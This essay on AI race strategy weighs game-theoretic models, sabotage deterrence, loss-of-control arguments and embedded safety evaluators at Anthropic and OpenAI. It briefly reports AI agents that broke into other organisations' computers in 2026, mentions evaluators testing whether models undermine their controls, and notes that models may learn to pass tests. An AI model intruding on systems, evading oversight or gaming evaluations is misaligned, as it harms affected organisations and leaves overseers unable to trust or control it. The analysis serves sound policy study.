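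They also expect inspections to be fairly easy, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres that are visible to satellites and look different from civilian ones. They admit that inspections would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed less computing power. Their expectation was more plausible when they wrote. Companies now build very large data centres for ordinary business, which makes a forbidden project harder to pick out.

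Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change two of its values. They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race adds a danger of catastrophe. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They say that racing is then no longer always the better choice. That is correct, but on these numbers a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races.

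The revised numbers alone therefore don't favour restraint, and the weight falls on their further claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Let $x$ be the chance that the rival races if we do, and $y$ the chance that it races if we hold back. Racing is worth $3-2x$ on average and holding back is worth $3-3y$, so holding back is better only if

$$y < \tfrac{2}{3}x$$

If China is 90 per cent likely to race when America does, restraint is the better choice for America only if it brings the likelihood of China racing below 60 per cent. By Sakharov's account, American restraint in 1950 would have changed nothing, so going ahead would have been the better choice under the same numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think China today is different, because it is not yet committed to a race.

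### Sabotage by the losing side

A government that expects to lose can also try to stop the winner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should make sabotage an established threat. It calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would secretly sabotage the project. If that failed, they could use open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each country would expect this, none would try to rush ahead.

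Schmidt and Wang warned against racing to superintelligence, even though both had urged Washington to compete harder with China. In a passage that the "Triple Risk" paper quotes, they and a co-author write that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

If they are right about sabotage, the invented example overstates the builder's chance of winning, because the 70 per cent figure is based on a rival that only competes. If the rival can wreck the project in half of the cases where the builder would have won, and then wins itself, the builder's chance falls to 35 per cent. Building then carries a risk of about 40 per cent, so abstaining is at least as safe even if the rival is almost certain to build.

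But nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for this. A government can tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but there is no clear moment when an AI project becomes intolerable, and officials could bomb a data centre by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if every government believes in it. Better security might rule out quiet sabotage and leave missiles as the only option. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without giant data centres, leaving no obvious target. They conclude that the threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence for a while, but that it carries a risk of nuclear war they can't compare precisely with the risk from a race.

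### If nobody can control the system

The people who build a weapon do not always decide how others use it. At a dinner after the Soviet test of November 1955, Sakharov proposed a toast that such bombs should explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a coarse joke implying that the scientists should make the weapon strong and let others aim it.

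The builders of a superintelligent AI might be unable to control it, whatever their intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, they respond to readers who ask whether it is smarter to rush ahead so that the good guys have the lead. They say that current methods do not produce AI that wants what its makers intended, and that engineers do not understand their systems well enough to correct this in time. "The AI’s preferences aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest," they write, so they consider the builder's character irrelevant.

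Their argument removes the merit premise without relying on any fault in the builder. How far it does so depends on how likely control is to fail. In the table below, a loss of control is always a catastrophe. If control succeeds, a well-meaning builder still causes a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, and its rival 60 per cent of the time. For simplicity, whichever country builds is certain to finish first.

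| Chance that nobody can control the system | Catastrophe if we build | Catastrophe if the rival builds | How likely the rival must be to build before our building is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 64 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 55 per cent | 80 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 91 per cent | 96 per cent | 95 per cent |

In every row, the rival is six times as likely to misuse the system. So two people who agree completely about China can disagree about whether to build, because one expects engineers to solve the control problem and the other doesn't.

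Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that engineers will fail, but few researchers are as sure. The "Triple Risk" paper cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 were far from superintelligent, and people stopped them.

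Supporters of a careful builder can also object that control depends partly on skill and patience. If such a builder could reduce its own chance of losing control from 50 to 30 per cent, while its rival's stayed at 50, its total risk would fall from 55 to 37 per cent. Building would then be safer than holding back if the rival was more than 46 per cent likely to build. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody is anywhere near that level of skill. Even a builder with that skill would need time to use it, and a race leaves less time.

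## How a claim of good intent can be tested

A builder that claims to be careful makes a race safer only if the claim is true, and outsiders have to judge whether it is. The builder's own statements are the easiest evidence to find, but they are nearly worthless because careless builders make the same ones.

### Why words prove little

Suppose an observer is 70 per cent sure that a party means well. Well-meaning parties claim good intent 98 per cent of the time, and others claim it 95 per cent of the time. After the party makes the claim, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it means well at

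$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.98}{0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.95} \approx 0.71$$

The observer has learned almost nothing. If the party instead does something that 60 per cent of well-meaning parties would do, but only 10 per cent of the others, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.60}{0.70 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.10} \approx 0.93$$

| What the party does | Share of well-meaning parties that do it | Share of others that do it | Chance that the party means well |
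|---|---|---|---|
| Claims good intent | 98 per cent | 95 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Makes no such claim | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Performs the act | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Does not perform it | 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 51 per cent |

Claiming good intent proves little, but staying silent would look suspicious, so everyone has a reason to make the claim, whatever they intend. Repeating it doesn't help either, because someone willing to lie once would also be willing to repeat the lie.

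Scholars call a statement cheap talk if it is easy to make whether or not the speaker means well. A costly signal is an act that a party with bad intentions would find much harder to perform than one with good intentions. This difference matters more than how hard the act is overall. A government that publicly burned a billion dollars wouldn't show good intent, because an aggressor could burn the money just as easily.

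### How large a concession has to be

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal gets its meaning from convention, as a diplomatic note does, and a liar can send one as easily as anyone else. An index is evidence that an observer thinks a liar would struggle to fake, such as the movement of an army or a conversation the speakers thought was private. Later writers' "costly signals" are closer to Jervis's indices than to his signals.

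People can fake an index too, once they know someone relies on it. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few new bombers past the foreign guests more than once. American analysts counted the aircraft and overestimated the Soviet bomber force.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how a government could prove its intentions with a concession, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains his model with two governments that meet twice. At each meeting, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or compete. The second meeting is worth the following to each kind of government.

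| | Both cooperate | It competes and the other cooperates | Both compete | It cooperates and the other competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Aggressor** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by $w$, so a small $w$ means little is at stake. Let $t$ be the probability each government assigns to the other being a security seeker. Suppose both expect security seekers to cooperate at the first meeting and aggressors to compete. A government that competes at the first meeting will then get no cooperation later.

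An aggressor can take what it can get immediately, which is worth $2tw$ on average. Or it can pretend to be peaceful and exploit the other government at the second meeting, which is worth $t(w+2) - (1-t)w$. It will give up the pretence only if

$$w > 2t$$

For a security seeker, cooperating is worth $t(2w+2) - (1-t)w$ and competing is worth $tw$. If $t$ is below one-half, it will take the risk of cooperating only if

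$$w < \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

If each government sees a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful, cooperating at their first meeting shows good intent only if that meeting matters between two-thirds and twice as much as the second. If less is at stake, an aggressor will also cooperate, so that it can gain more later. If more is at stake, a peaceful government will be too afraid to cooperate.

Kydd concluded that two security seekers can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. That is correct in the model, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. When $t$ is 0.1, $w$ has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and a government that slightly misjudges its rival's fear will miss that range.

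### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, within two years, whatever other countries did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and bring home assault troops and river-crossing units.

The units Gorbachev chose to cut were better evidence of his intent than the number of men. Khrushchev had announced a larger cut in 1956, and Dulles had attributed it to economic need. But an army that plans to advance across West Germany needs tanks near the border and equipment for crossing rivers, so Gorbachev was giving up some of what an aggressor would especially want. By NATO's count, though, the Soviet Union and its allies would still have more than twice as many tanks in Europe as NATO.

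The US government had not expected the speech. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators that month that if his office had predicted such a cut, people would have called for him to be fired. George Bush became president six weeks later and ordered a policy review that lasted for months. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over. Scowcroft later wrote that he had thought Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet Union to compete better with the West.

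That suspicion was reasonable. A sceptic might be 30 per cent sure that Gorbachev means well, and think that 60 per cent of well-meaning leaders would make these cuts. If he thinks only 10 per cent of ill-meaning leaders would make them, the cuts should raise his confidence to 72 per cent. But if he thinks 30 per cent of ill-meaning leaders would make them to save money, his confidence should rise only to 46 per cent. Two officials could therefore reason correctly about the same speech and still disagree about whether to trust Gorbachev.

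In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. This was harder to explain as a way of gaining time, because an aggressor saving money to keep an empire would hardly have let it go.

Reagan had needed less persuading than Bush. In Moscow in May 1988, six months before the speech, a reporter asked him whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire. He said no, explaining that he had been talking about another time. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that this difference is typical. Leaders rely heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid evidence, such as their own meetings with a rival. Intelligence agencies look mainly at the rival's weapons and forces, which they are good at counting.

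A concession may persuade a government's analysts but not its president, or the reverse. Personal impressions are also risky evidence. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was right, but Chamberlain had formed his mistaken view of Hitler in much the same way.

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argued in 2015 that the intentions of great powers remain inscrutable whatever they do. Leaders keep their aims private, almost any concession has more than one possible motive, and a later government may want something different. Russia's invasion of Ukraine supports the last point. Anyone who relied on Gorbachev's military cuts to predict Russia's intentions in 2022 would have been wrong, even if they had read Gorbachev correctly. But the United States could cooperate with him without knowing what a later government would want. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet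 Union signed a treaty, with inspections, that limited tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe.

### Whether people respond to costly signals

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random and gave each one the payoffs of either a security seeker or an aggressor. Players knew their own type, but knew only that their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being a security seeker. The first meeting was worth between a fifth as much and twice as much as the second. After the first meeting, players could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing their partner's type.

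Riskier signals were more reliable, as Kydd had predicted. Security seekers made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when little was at stake, but nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperation had been riskier.

But they trusted each other much less than the model predicted. According to the model, pairs of security seekers should nearly always have ended up cooperating in most conditions. At the best level of stakes, they did so just over 40 per cent of the time. Even with high initial trust, the figure never rose above 54 per cent. When initial trust was low and the stakes were middling, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

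Some players lost money through excessive suspicion. In one high-trust condition, a security seeker who cooperated at the first meeting could expect to earn 91 cents, and one who competed could expect 65. In conditions where security seekers should have cooperated, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

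Yoder and Haynes conclude that costly signals reduce the security dilemma but don't remove it. Officials may be better than students at using these signals, and they have years in which to exchange them. But their task is harder in one respect, because a rival state might cooperate just to save money on tanks, which nobody in the laboratory could have done.

People who most need reassurance may be the hardest to reassure. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Participants already inclined to trust changed their minds most in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed participants' views further apart. In another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups revised their beliefs less than individuals did. This is discouraging because governments usually make these judgements in groups.

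### Inspection can expose the inspected

A government that can't tell what its rival intends can still ask to inspect the rival's weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this often fails because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can endanger the other.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles on trucks and promises to build no more. A rival that attacked without warning could find and destroy 30 of them. To check the promise, inspectors have to find and count the missiles. If what they learned let the rival destroy 90, the country would be much less safe, even if it had kept its promise. If the inspectors saw fewer missiles, the country would be safer, but the rival would have to worry about the ones they had missed.

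Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The UN required Saddam Hussein to give up his chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the inspectors, partly because the organisations that hid weapons also guarded Saddam. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations' sites. The next month, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations.

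In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it looked, because he had reasons to obstruct them even after he had destroyed the weapons. Suspicion of him was still natural, since he had lied to inspectors for years.

Negotiators can sometimes limit what an inspection reveals. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors worked at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant in Utah. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not learn where the other side kept the missiles the treaty allowed. This was possible because missiles are large and have to leave the factory by road or rail, whereas AI models are much easier to move unseen.

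### Evaluators inside Anthropic

AI companies face a commercial version of this problem, because an inspector who can check a company's safety can also learn how it builds its models. In September 2026 Amodei said that giving outside evaluators employee-like access was the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving them that access whether or not other companies did. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

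The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal tools that October. They can publish what they find about risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed in advance, and that METR can complain publicly if Anthropic removes too much. The evaluators do not normally see how Anthropic designs its models, because they may also work for its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some details of its safety work could help malicious people.

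These terms are much better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September, METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

Letting evaluators in is a credible signal of good intent only if they are free to report unwelcome findings, as METR has done. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

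The same day, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). The result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down and which was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that cared only about its share price would probably have refused METR access.

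But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had begun this study before the six evaluators arrived, on terms that let Anthropic remove anything not already public. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster.

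His reason is good if the danger comes from speed, as METR thinks it may. A company that only wanted to protect its secrets would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement as long as METR is independent.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's critical findings partly answer the worry about independence, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. In November Amodei proposed that legislation on advanced AI should include embedded evaluators, which would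 remove that difference if Congress agreed.

Evaluators can also leak secrets without meaning to. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that others probed its systems in May. It believes neither group obtained anything sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what it sees.

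### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive.

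This is much less than employees have. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, saying that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

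Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which may bias its coverage, but thezvi, who welcomed the programme, also thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. It also quotes one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, who may have a grievance but saw the negotiations with evaluators from inside. He had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

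The agreements still have some value. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal.

A company willing to trade public safety for profit might well agree to all this, because it would know in advance roughly what the evaluators could see. Suppose 80 per cent of careful companies and 50 per cent of careless ones would accept such a programme. An observer who was 70 per cent sure of OpenAI's good intentions should then become 79 per cent sure, whereas a more demanding act could justify 93 per cent. Altman's September promise should raise that confidence little further until OpenAI carries it out.

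Even with full access, evaluators can't yet certify that a company's models are safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests. Evaluators can still find out whether a company hides bad news or ignores its own rules, which is good evidence about its intentions.

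These programmes also do little to reassure a worried official in Beijing. METR is an American organisation and does not check what the American government plans to do with AI. If Chinese inspectors had the same access, they could learn how to build the models, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be much more severe.

### Pauses and unreleased models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 to improve safety, as Cotra notes. A company that pauses in a close race risks falling behind its competitors, so a pause can be evidence of good intent. But both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and a company that cared only about lawsuits would also have paused. California did sue OpenAI that November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A long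 pause without a recent scandal would be better evidence.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has slowed down. Amodei's call to "pace" AI development does not mean halting training, and he set no speed for Anthropic. METR's figures therefore do not show that he broke his word, especially since most of the year they cover came before his September essay. But keeping a promise that no speed would break is little proof of good intent. The speed limits Amodei proposed in November would be easier to test if they included numbers that evaluators could measure.

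A company that keeps a finished model from the public loses sales, and anyone can see that the model is not on sale. But the company gives up less if it uses the model to build the next one. According to the Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive, though that estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to judge their own productivity badly. Keeping a model for internal use may protect the public from criminals who would misuse it, but a company that cared only about winning the race could do the same.

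### The accord and the channel to Beijing

In late September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary. Signing it required very little of a company, and refusing would have annoyed the president, so careful and careless companies both had reason to sign. An observer therefore can't use the signatures to tell which of the six companies are careful.

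The accord may be more useful as a standard for judging what its signatories do next. OpenAI cited it when announcing its evaluators in November, which ITPro treats as a sign that political pressure had forced the company to act. If so, the accord may have improved OpenAI's conduct, but conduct under pressure is weaker evidence of good intentions than the same conduct without it. It would be easier to judge a company that signed the accord and then gave no outside evaluators access.

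The White House also announced steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Setting up a hotline requires little of either government. A government with bad intentions would also want one, since it might receive useful warnings while choosing what to report. A hotline can also fail when the two sides most need it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

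How the governments use the channel would be better evidence of their intent than its existence. After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By then, admitting the accident revealed little about Soviet honesty, because the Swedes already knew something had happened. If Washington or Beijing used the new channel to report a serious AI accident of its own that the other could not have discovered, it would give up a secret and some prestige. A government that wanted only an advantage would be much less likely to do so.
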